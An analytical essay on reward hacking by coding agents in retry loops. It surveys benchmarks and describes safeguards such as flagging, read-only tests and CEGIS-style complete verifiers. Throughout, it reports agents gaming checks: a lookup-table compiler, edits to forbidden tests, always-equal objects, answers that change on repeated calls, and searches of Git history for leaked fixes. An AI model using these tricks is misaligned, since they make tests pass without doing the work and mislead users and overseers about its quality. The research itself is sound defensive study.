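Current agents can write whole systems, which leaves far more behaviour untested. SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures the result on 30 tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a specification, some starter code and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out query does both. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests.

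The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, with a range of models. Nearly all settings ended with visible scores close to 100%, so the models differed mainly in their held-out scores. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores because they passed more of the held-out tests, but even the strongest model had a gap.

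The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide, since the trend has an R² of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of tests that check features one at a time.

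They also varied the loop around each agent, using AIDE's tree search, Huntley's single chain of revisions, and Karpathy's loop, which keeps the best-scoring solution so far. None was reliably better than the others. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three. Codex did best on held-out tests with AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. More steps did not reliably help. The typical gap never closed during the search, and the gap in the worst runs often widened.

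The most blatant case came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up each program and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded that compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

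Most gaps have more ordinary causes. In the database task, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each type of SQL clause. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table, because the parts shared no record of which columns existed. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not "deliberately reward hacking", and they found deliberate exploits rare overall.

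### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call Δ the "reward hacking gap". They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both suites. That is true, but an agent with a positive gap may simply have failed to finish a hard job, without gaming the tests.

Some gap is likely even without gaming, because tests that combine features are harder to pass. Suppose each feature works in 95% of uses and the failures are independent. Single-feature tests then pass 95% of the time and three-feature tests pass 86% of the time (0.95³), so ordinary bugs alone produce a gap of 9 points.

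In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) found a large shortfall even when agents had no visible tests to optimise against. Agents extended their own programs across 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and saw only specifications with a few examples. The strongest model, GPT 5.5, passed all the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of stages. It passed every test of the current stage's requirements at only 28.1%. These percentages count stages, not individual tests, so they cannot be compared directly with Δ, but they do show that agents often get the obvious behaviour right and miss other requirements.

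Δ is also a poor measure of quality, as four programs from SpecBench show.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored compiler outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Database with disconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| Unfinished compiler that AIDE discarded | 53% | 43% | 10 points |

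The unfinished compiler has the smallest gap, although Claude's compiler is far better. A program that does nothing would have a gap of zero. The finding about longer searches is also harder to interpret, because the gap can grow while a program improves. If a program's visible score rises from 50% to 100% and its held-out score from 40% to 70%, the gap triples from 10 to 30 points.

When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so agents there could connect the features once the tests required it. The same change widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points and made little difference on several other tasks, which suggests that the causes of the gap differ by task.

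Δ is best read as the amount by which the visible score overstates the quality of the work. This overstatement matters to a user who sees only the test report, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A search for cheating would catch the lookup table but not the disconnected database. Comparing the held-out scores of agents given the visible tests with those of agents given only the specification would better isolate the effect of seeing the tests.

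### Faster kernels that do not speed up training

An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), studied loops that optimise a score. It used 43 tasks from KernelBench, where the agent speeds up a GPU kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor). The agent saw how fast the kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured how fast a full model trained with it. They also used 10 algorithm-design tasks from ALE-Bench, where the agent saw its score on a few test cases and the researchers scored its solution on the full set.

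The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps per task, three times in each setting. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. This was true of 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench. Without any countermeasure, the KernelBench rate ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

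The problem grew as the search went on. On KernelBench, the reported figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract describes this figure as the percentage of reward hacking, but the body describes it as the gap between success on the public and private measures, so it is not directly comparable with the 73.8%. The researchers suggest that the early steps capture most of the real improvements and that later steps increasingly select changes that help only the public score.

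As with SpecBench, the label covers more than cheating. Some exploits were serious, such as turning off gradient calculation, without which a model cannot learn. But a kernel can also be faster without noticeably speeding up training. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which small variations between measurements could hide. The high rates therefore show that the public score was a poor guide to training speed, but not how often the agents exploited it.

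The researchers also tried having the agent review its own work. At certain points, they showed the model the history of its changes and scores and asked it to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. They then added its criticism to later prompts.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
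| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

*(Share of optimisations that improved only the public score.)*

Reviewing after each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. It is also unclear why reviews after 15% of steps would help when reviews after 10% or 20% did not. With three runs per setting, part of the pattern may be chance. Selection was still based on the public score under self-review, so a change that exploited that score could still be selected.

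However, optimising a score does not always make agents hack more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), reward hacking on kernel tasks declined over successive versions of an agent, although the versions were selected by their scores on other kinds of task.

### When revision damages correct work

Feedback can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If the check rejects a correct answer, a resampling loop wastes one try, but an agent in a refinement loop may change the answer until the check accepts it. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, refinement reached a pass on 22 issues. On three of them, the first patch had already satisfied the projects' own tests, and two of those three patches failed those tests after refinement. The 22 passes reached through refinement therefore added only five resolved issues.

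Whether feedback helps or harms can depend on the quality of the tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a trained coding agent resolved 68.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified before it received feedback. After it revised its patches using tests from a model trained to write tests, it resolved 72.6%. When the tests came from the same model before that training, it resolved 64.6%, fewer than it had without feedback.

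An agent can break correct work even when the feedback is accurate. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise faulty solutions to 30 short programming problems. Each run made three revisions, whether or not the program already worked, and each type of feedback was tested in 150 runs. With detailed reports on the current program, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision, but only 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. The share of runs that had produced a correct program at some point rose from 82.0% after the first revision to 85.3% after the third, so the later revisions fixed some programs but broke more.

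A short formula gives the point at which another revision does more harm than good. Let q be the share of programs that are correct now, r the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and d the chance that it damages a correct one. The next revision changes the share of correct programs by

(1 − q)r − qd,

which is negative when q is greater than r/(r + d). From the published percentages, the second revision repaired 4 of 27 wrong programs and damaged 26 of 123 correct ones, so r was about 15% and d about 21%. At these rates, another revision does harm on average once more than 41% of the programs are correct, and 82% already were.

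More detailed feedback was better at first, but the advantage did not last. With only pass-or-fail feedback, 70.0% of programs were correct after one revision and 72.0% after three, slightly more than with detailed reports. Larger agents may behave differently, but there is little evidence on them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared types of feedback on 55 real software issues with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet and found no detectable difference, but it estimated that a reliable test would have needed seven to nine times as many issues.

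The simplest protection is to stop the loop once the check passes. Gao and colleagues replayed their 900 recorded runs, which covered six types of feedback, under different stopping rules. When a run ended as soon as the model said its program was finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the visible tests, 2.4% were wrong, and the share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%.

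Loops that optimise a score have no natural place to stop, so they need to keep earlier versions. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to speed up programs, they restored or selected an earlier version in 206 of 480 runs.

A loop should also discard old feedback. Gao and colleagues gave models a correct program together with a failure report from an earlier, wrong version. Qwen2.5-14B damaged 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 of 135 when the report described the current program. An irrelevant text of the same length led it to damage 17, so part of the harm came from the extra text in the prompt. In one task, the program had to shift each letter by 4 places, and an earlier version had shifted them by 12. Given the old report, the smaller 7B model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs.

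To prevent such losses, Gao and colleagues propose a "typed revision contract". The loop ties each test report to the exact version of the code that produced it, and ignores reports on other versions. The agent must choose explicitly between keeping the code, submitting a patch and asking for help. This matters because in five runs the 7B model had answered only that it was done, and the loop had treated this as a broken patch to a correct program. The loop also saves the last version that passed, and replaces it only with a patch that passes the tests.

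They tested the combined rules in 540 runs, half with the rules and half without, starting from correct and incorrect solutions to 27 of the problems. The agent damaged 13 of 135 correct programs without the rules and none with them, but all 13 losses came from three problems, so the difference could be chance. The agent also repaired fewer incorrect programs with the rules, 93 of 135 compared with 100. This is probably because the loop discarded partial fixes, so the agent could not build on them.

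Gao and colleagues decided in advance that the rules would succeed only if they reduced the number of wrong programs accepted as finished and lowered correct completions by no more than five percentage points. They could not show that the rules met either condition. Accepted wrong programs fell from 1 in 270 to none, too small a change to count as evidence. Correct completions fell from 219 to 211, and the uncertainty around that drop included losses of more than five points.

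## What repeated rejection does: honest repair or gaming the check

After a rejection, an agent can repair the work or look for another way to pass the check. The loop ends when either one works, and the log records the same pass in both cases.

### Two routes to a pass

Suppose that in each round the agent produces an honest solution that passes with probability h, and a gamed one that passes with probability g. If both rates stay constant, the number of earlier rejections cancels out, as it did for resampling, and gaming accounts for this share of passes:

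g / (g + h).

| | h | g | Share of passes from gaming | Runs that pass within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable task | 0.20 | 0.02 | 9% | 92% |
| Hard task | 0.02 | 0.05 | 71% | 52% |
| Hard task, check harder to game | 0.02 | 0.005 | 20% | 22% |

The odds that a pass came from gaming are 25 times as high on the hard task as on the manageable one. Gaming is only 2.5 times as common on the hard task, but honest solutions are one-tenth as common.

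Making the check harder to game raises honest passes from 15% of runs to 18%, because fewer runs end early with a gamed pass. The share of runs that pass at all falls from 52% to 22%.

This model is only meant to explain. Its rates are invented, and real agents may not have stable rates. It also leaves out honest mistakes that the check misses.

### When rejection feeds gaming

Both rates can change from round to round. A failure message can raise h by showing the agent what to repair. It can also raise g, because an agent that sees an input and its expected output can write a special case for that input. Repeated failure might also make the agent more willing to try this.

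Repeated rejection favors honest repair over gaming when feedback raises the chance of an honest repair by a larger proportion than the chance of a gamed pass. It favors gaming when the agent runs out of ideas for honest repairs while learning more about the check.

Suppose that in the first round, each run has a 0.10 chance of passing through honest repair (h) and a 0.02 chance of passing by gaming the check (g). Gaming then accounts for 17% of first-round passes. If h rises by 0.10 each round and g stays the same, that share falls to 5% by the fourth round. If h instead falls by 0.02 each round and g rises by 0.02, the share reaches 67% by the fourth round. In this second case, 12% of the remaining runs pass in every round, so the pass rate doesn't show the shift toward gaming.

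Gaming can also become more common among late passes even when rejection has no effect on the agent. In a backlog split evenly between the manageable and hard tasks in the table, gaming accounts for 24% of first-round passes and 47% of tenth-round passes, because the manageable tasks finish sooner and hard tasks make up a larger share of later rounds. To find out whether rejection itself causes gaming, researchers have to vary the rejections or the information that comes with them.

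### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming separately from ability by reducing h to zero. They altered the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the specification, like a leap-year test that wrongly expects "yes" for 2100. They told agents to put the specification first, so any pass meant the agent had violated the specification.

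In the "one-off" version of each task, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can satisfy both. The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short algorithmic problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test suite that the original fix or the unmodified program could pass. Agents could read and edit the test files, although the instructions forbade edits. They had up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests.

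GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Stronger models generally gamed more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gaming was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

Some of the methods are hard to explain as misunderstandings. One conflicting test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counted as equal to any string. Another test expected different outputs for the same input, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept track of the number of calls and changed the answer on the second one. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

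In other cases, the agent's intent is less clear. One task asked for a fix to Django code that used outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading. A pass on an impossible task therefore proves that the code violates the specification, but not that the agent meant to cheat.

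### How instructions and test access change the rate

The figures above come from runs with a strict prompt, which told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Zhong and colleagues compared this prompt with three looser ones on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests. GPT-5 gamed 92% of tasks at the loose end of the range and 1% with the strict prompt, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompt wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original problems.

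Part of this drop comes from a clearer instruction. An agent told to follow the specification and pass all tests cannot do both, and one that writes a special case to pass the tests follows only the second instruction. Many retry loops similarly tell an agent to continue until the tests pass. Wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

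Hiding the tests cut gaming to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. In the model, hidden tests lower both g and h. Making the tests read-only restored the original performance and stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still write special cases for the tests or use objects that compare as equal to everything.

### What the rejections themselves add

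Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with several. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting versions, which can only be passed by gaming the tests. If 10 of every 100 tasks in a backlog had impossible tests, the extra attempts would add 2.7 passes on the sound tasks and 0.5 gamed passes. The added gamed passes would outnumber the added passes on sound tasks only if more than three eighths of the tasks were impossible. But some of the passes on ordinary tasks may also be gamed, since the researchers found edited tests and special cases there too.

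These numbers do not fit a constant gaming rate. If every submission had an independent 33% chance of a gamed pass, ten submissions would produce one on 98% of tasks, but the observed figure was 38%. Most of the gaming happened without any formal rejection. Agents could run code, so they could see that a test was failing before they submitted. The comparison therefore measures the effect of extra submissions, not the full effect of failing a test.

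More recently, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) tested whether a history of failure affects how often agents game the check. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 44 model versions 20 simple Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. In some runs, the prompt said that the agent's previous three attempts had failed and that another failure would be escalated. Agents gamed the check in 67.2% of these runs, compared with 64.7% of runs without pressure. When the prompt threatened to shut down agents that failed, the rate was 61.4%. Model version explained 44% of the variation in gaming, while the task and the type of pressure together explained 5%.

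This shows that a sentence about past failure has little effect, but failure itself may still matter. The agents could run the tests in every condition, so even those under no pressure could see the fifth test fail. Several versions also gamed nearly every task or none, which left little room for pressure to make a difference.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied what agents saw before they submitted. The tasks again contained a faulty test, and the instructions forbade cheating on it. In one experiment, none of 155 agents cheated when the shared record of their teammates' work was empty, but 14% did when it showed six teammates' honest code failing the tests. In another, showing agents a short piece of code with a working cheat raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Both failure and knowledge of the check can therefore raise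 g, at least for some models.

One sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted had a larger effect. With it, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Retry loops often include such a sentence because it describes how they work.

Vaid also found that catching a cheat does not remove its influence. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the shared record went on to cheat. If a refinement loop keeps rejected cheats in its memory, later attempts may copy them too. The effect depends heavily on the model, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

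### Letting the agent stop

In the main ImpossibleBench runs, an agent that refused to game the tests still had to complete a fixed number of turns. The strict prompt told it to stop and explain, but the loop sent more feedback after a failed submission. Li's web-page test had the same problem.

Zhong and colleagues therefore let an agent that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention`. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little.

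The option to flag the task adds a third way for the loop to end in the two-route model. Let q be the chance that the agent flags the task in each round. If the rates are constant, the share of finished runs that end in gaming is g/(g + h + q). On an impossible task h is zero, so a share of 9% would mean the agent is about ten times as likely to flag the task as to game it.

This result is good evidence that the structure of the loop affects gaming, because the models and tasks stayed the same. It does not show which part of the change mattered. The flag ended the rejections, but the added instruction also stated that stopping was acceptable, which may have lowered g by itself. The option only helps if the agent uses it, as the result for Claude Opus 4.1 shows.

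Even without a formal way to stop, agents often tell the user about the conflict. From a sample of 120 final reports, Ozer and colleagues estimated that agents disclosed it in roughly half (38% to 65%) of the runs in which they gamed the check. A loop that reads only the pass or fail result misses these warnings, so a user should at least keep the final report with the accepted code.

### Newer models on impossible tasks

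The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic has since run its own impossible coding tests for its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of the problems, and 20.0% when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0%, and 37.5% when told not to.

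The same instruction gave mixed results when the models operated a computer through its graphical interface. On impossible tasks of this kind, it lowered the rate for Claude Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). So a prompt that works for one model or task may fail for another.

By October 2026, models differed widely in how often they gamed the check. In tests by Ozer and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did, while Kimi K3.1 Pro did in 90% of runs. Zero in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the tests used single Python functions, which are much simpler than SWE-bench tasks. But the results show that an agent can face a test it cannot pass honestly and still not game it.

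### Does gaming begin where honest work runs out?

The two-route model predicts that gaming will make up more of the passes on hard tasks, even if g is the same everywhere. ImpossibleBench offers some evidence against the stronger claim that agents turn to gaming because they cannot find an honest solution. Agents gamed the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easier.

Because h was zero on every impossible task, this comparison measures only g. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut takes longer to find in a complicated codebase, so difficulty can lower both rates. Gaming will still account for a larger share of passes on hard tasks if h falls faster than g.

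The mechanism behind the stronger claim is clearer in training. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write GPU kernels by rewarding correct, fast code. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace, or called it from inside its own code. Baronio and colleagues argue that such gaming typically appears when a task is too hard for the model, because the gamed kernels are then probably the only ones that earn a reward.

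The training method makes this worse. For each task, the model writes 16 answers, and the training step strengthens or weakens each one according to

advantage = (its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards.

If one gamed kernel gets a reward of 1 and the other 15 get 0, its advantage is about 3.9. If eight kernels get 1 and eight get 0, each successful one has an advantage of 1. Training reinforces a gamed kernel almost four times as strongly when all the others fail as when seven honest ones also succeed. The model is then more likely to produce it again in a later run on the same kind of task.

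Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but the gaming continued. On some tasks, the model rewrote only the simple operations and used the existing PyTorch library for the computationally heavy ones. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's operators.

Their scoring formula may explain why ability alone was not enough. A correct kernel scored 0.3 points plus its speed relative to the reference. Code that left the heavy computation to PyTorch could run at about the reference speed and score 1.3, whereas an honest kernel at half that speed would score 0.8. A model could therefore score higher by gaming the check even when it was able to write an honest kernel. The paper doesn't report how often either model gamed the check, so it illustrates the mechanism without measuring how much ability matters.

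Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, also report that shortcuts overtook genuine attempts earliest on hard tasks, where valid solutions were scarce. They then trained a model while an automated system detected exploits and repaired the checks that had let them through. Over the whole run, gaming fell from 36.9% of attempts to 0.06%. The model correctly solved 46.7% of separate tasks at least once in eight tries, compared with 21.7% after training without repairs.

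Before training, that share was 24.2%. Training on the exploitable checks therefore taught the model almost nothing useful, while training on repaired ones nearly doubled its success. Because the runs started from the same model but used different checks, this is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation between gaming and difficulty. It shows that an easily gamed check can prevent a model from learning to do the task honestly.

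### Searching for an answer that is not there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested finished models on software problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them. Some searched the project's Git history for the official fix, then the database where Git stores its files, and then the whole file system for newer code or hidden tests. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems.

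This fits the idea that agents look for shortcuts when honest work fails, but it does not prove it. Hard problems also take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to try a shortcut. If an agent had a 2% chance of searching for the answer at every step, 18% of ten-step runs and 87% of hundred-step runs would include at least one search. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the rate of searches per step before and after failures.

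Gui argues that the behaviour is a habit that models picked up in training environments where the answer did leak. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) documents how such a habit can form. Its training environments contained each project's full history, including the commit that fixed the bug, which a single Git command could reveal. In one run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts that looked beyond the current version rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. These searches raised average reward by 0.30. In response, the developers deleted the later history from the environments.

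The two explanations are compatible. Training can give an agent the habit of looking for leaked answers, and task difficulty can determine how often it has a reason or the time to look. If the habit comes from training, removing leaks from the user's own environment makes the search fail but does not stop the agent from trying.

### Agents selected on scores they cannot see

Pressure to score well doesn't always encourage gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a case in which agents selected for high scores gamed less. A system called AIDE² repeatedly rewrote the code of a research agent based on AIDE. The agent could see a public score while it improved programs, but AIDE² kept a rewrite only if the programs the agent chose did better on private data. In eight days, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

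The researchers then tested the agents on GPU kernels, a type of task not used in the selection. They measured reward hacking much as in the earlier KernelBench experiment, by whether a kernel's speed gain carried over to training. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for the step 47 version and 32% for the final version, from step 85. The rate was also 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

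A plausible explanation is that AIDE² selects agents by their private scores. A change that exploits the public score doesn't raise the private one, so it gives an agent no advantage. In SpecBench, by contrast, agents saw only the visible tests, and more steps did not reliably close the gap between their results on those tests and on held-out ones.

The experiment did not test this explanation directly, because no otherwise identical run selected agents on public scores. The researchers also did not determine which rewrites caused the decline. After one rewrite, every prompt that asked for code also reminded the agent that private data would decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. That reminder alone might explain much of the decline, given how strongly wording affected GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench.

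Better search could also have contributed. The final agent explored several approaches in parallel instead of always building on the program with the highest score, and it worked from short summaries instead of its full history. These changes could have raised h by helping the agent find kernels that really speed up training. Another new rule, which penalised unusually high scores, cannot explain the decline, because a replay of the runs showed that it had never changed which program the agent chose.

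The measured decline is also uncertain. It is based on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the count fell from about 21 to 12. It covers agents from only one of three runs of AIDE². As in the earlier KernelBench experiment, the measure can wrongly count honest kernels.

The agent could also affect the private score to some extent. One task's scoring script failed every test case if a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch fixed a real fault, but an agent that can repair its own hidden check could also weaken it.

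## Checks for which a pass guarantees correctness

Some checks accept only correct work, so a pass on the millionth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first. Detailed feedback doesn't make a pass less trustworthy either, because there is no wrong work that passes for the agent to find. An ordinary test suite can accept wrong work, and a longer search gives the agent more chances to find it.

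This guarantee requires that the check be sound for the specification, that the specification match what the user wants, and that the agent be unable to alter the check or the data it reads. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a user asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,001, and a script multiplies the numbers the agent submits. If the script doesn't test that both numbers exceed 1, it is unsound because it accepts 1 × 1,001. A corrected script accepts 7 × 143, which meets the specification but doesn't help a user who wanted the prime factors, 7, 11 and 13. If the script reads its target from a file the agent can edit, the agent can change 1,001 to 15 and submit 3 × 5.

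Even when all three hold, the loop may never finish. An agent that has to split 1,009 in this way can search forever, because 1,009 is prime. The product of two secret 300-digit primes has factors that a computer could check in well under a second, but no publicly known method would find them in a reasonable time.

### Certificates and exhaustive tests

The factors of 1,001 are a certificate, meaning information that makes a claim easy to check however hard it was to find. Another kind of certificate is an assignment of values that satisfies a logical formula. Take the formula

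(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

Setting x and z to true and y to false makes all three parts true, as anyone can confirm by substitution. The same check works for a formula with a million parts that encodes, say, a factory schedule, and the script that does it is short enough for a person to read. A satisfying assignment proves that a solution exists, but a thousand failed attempts to find one do not prove that there is none. Proving that no solution exists requires a separate certificate, such as a record of a solver's deductions that a second program can replay.

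If a function has few enough possible inputs, the check can try them all. A leap-year function that covers the Gregorian calendar from its first full year, 1583, to 9999 has 8,417 possible inputs, and a computer can compare every answer with a trusted calendar almost instantly. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which take about 72 minutes to test at a million per second. At that rate, testing every 64-bit number would take about 585,000 years.

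Passing an exhaustive test also guarantees correctness only if the function always gives the same answer for the same input. One program in ImpossibleBench counted its calls and changed its answer on the second call, and trying every input once would miss that.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Refinement overfits when the feedback covers only some of the behaviour that matters. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, is a refinement loop that avoids this by searching all inputs for an error after each revision. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist, devised it to complete "sketches", which are programs with holes for the computer to fill. As *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes, researchers have since applied it much more widely. The algorithm is short:

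```
examples = empty
repeat:
    candidate = any program in the space that is right on all examples
    if there is none: return "no program in this space is correct"
    counterexample = any input on which candidate is wrong
    if there is none: return candidate
    add counterexample to examples
```

Here is a sketch of the leap-year function with three holes:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % A == 0 and (year % B != 0 or year % C == 0)
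```

Each hole can hold 4, 100 or 400, so there are 27 candidates. The synthesiser goes through them in order and skips any that are wrong on a stored example. The verifier compares each submitted candidate with the calendar for every year from 1583 to 9999 and reports the first error.

| Round | A, B, C | Years that get "yes" | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | Every fourth year | 1700, which was not a leap year |
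| 2 | 4, 4, 400 | Every 400th year | 1584, which was a leap year |
| 3 | 4, 100, 400 | Full Gregorian rule | None |

The second candidate overfits. It corrects the answer for 1700 but misclassifies nearly all leap years, and a loop that tested only 1700 would have returned it. CEGIS continues because the verifier can still find an error.

The verifier must therefore be complete, meaning it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* notes that some versions of CEGIS use a verifier that only searches for errors and cannot declare a program correct. These versions return a program in which the search found no errors, which is the same assurance a test suite gives.

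According to *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020), a complete verifier can use a logic solver to check whether any input violates the specification, rather than trying inputs one at a time. If the solver proves that none does, the program is correct for every input, even when there are infinitely many. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) gives a small example. A Lyapunov function certifies that a system settles to a resting point, and among other things it must be positive everywhere except at that point. The synthesiser proposes the function x, and the verifier rejects it with the counterexample x = −1. The synthesiser then proposes x², and the verifier proves that no real number is a counterexample.

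A complete verifier ensures that any program the loop returns is correct, but not that the loop ends. A finite set of candidates ensures that it ends, because each rejected candidate fails on an example that the loop now stores, so it never comes back. Every round therefore excludes at least one candidate, as *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains, and 27 candidates allow at most 27 rounds. With infinitely many candidates, CEGIS may or may not end, according to *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014). For example, if the synthesiser may write lookup tables of any length and the function has to work for every future year, the synthesiser can respond to each counterexample by adding one table entry. The loop then runs forever without returning a wrong function.

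Real verifiers also sometimes fail to prove that a correct program is correct, which is less dangerous than passing an incorrect one. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017) proves that a similar loop still succeeds with such a verifier if the loop builds its candidates from a finite set of conditions and the verifier can prove at least one candidate.

A language model can replace the synthesiser, but it may repeat an error that an earlier round ruled out. The loop can prevent this by running each new program on the stored examples before it calls the verifier. There is no practical limit to the programs a model can write, so the loop may return nothing, but with a complete verifier it still never returns a wrong program.

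### Fresh random tests

When there are too many inputs to try and no solver can handle the specification, random tests can still limit how often an accepted program is wrong. A candidate that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

With 300 tests, a candidate that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes at most 5% of the time. A user who tolerates a 5% risk of being wrong can therefore conclude from a pass that the candidate is wrong on at most about 1% of inputs.

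That is the figure for a single attempt, and a retry loop gets many chances to be lucky. Over N attempts, the chance that any candidate with an error rate above ε gets through is at most N × e^(−εn). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = ln(20N) / n,

which is about 3.3% for 1,000 attempts with 300 tests each. To bring the limit back to 1%, each attempt needs about 990 tests. A thousand times as many attempts thus require only 3.3 times as many tests.

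The correction matters in practice. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong on 3 years in 400, or 0.75%, so it passes 300 random tests about 10% of the time. An agent that submitted it unchanged ten times would have a two-thirds chance of getting it accepted.

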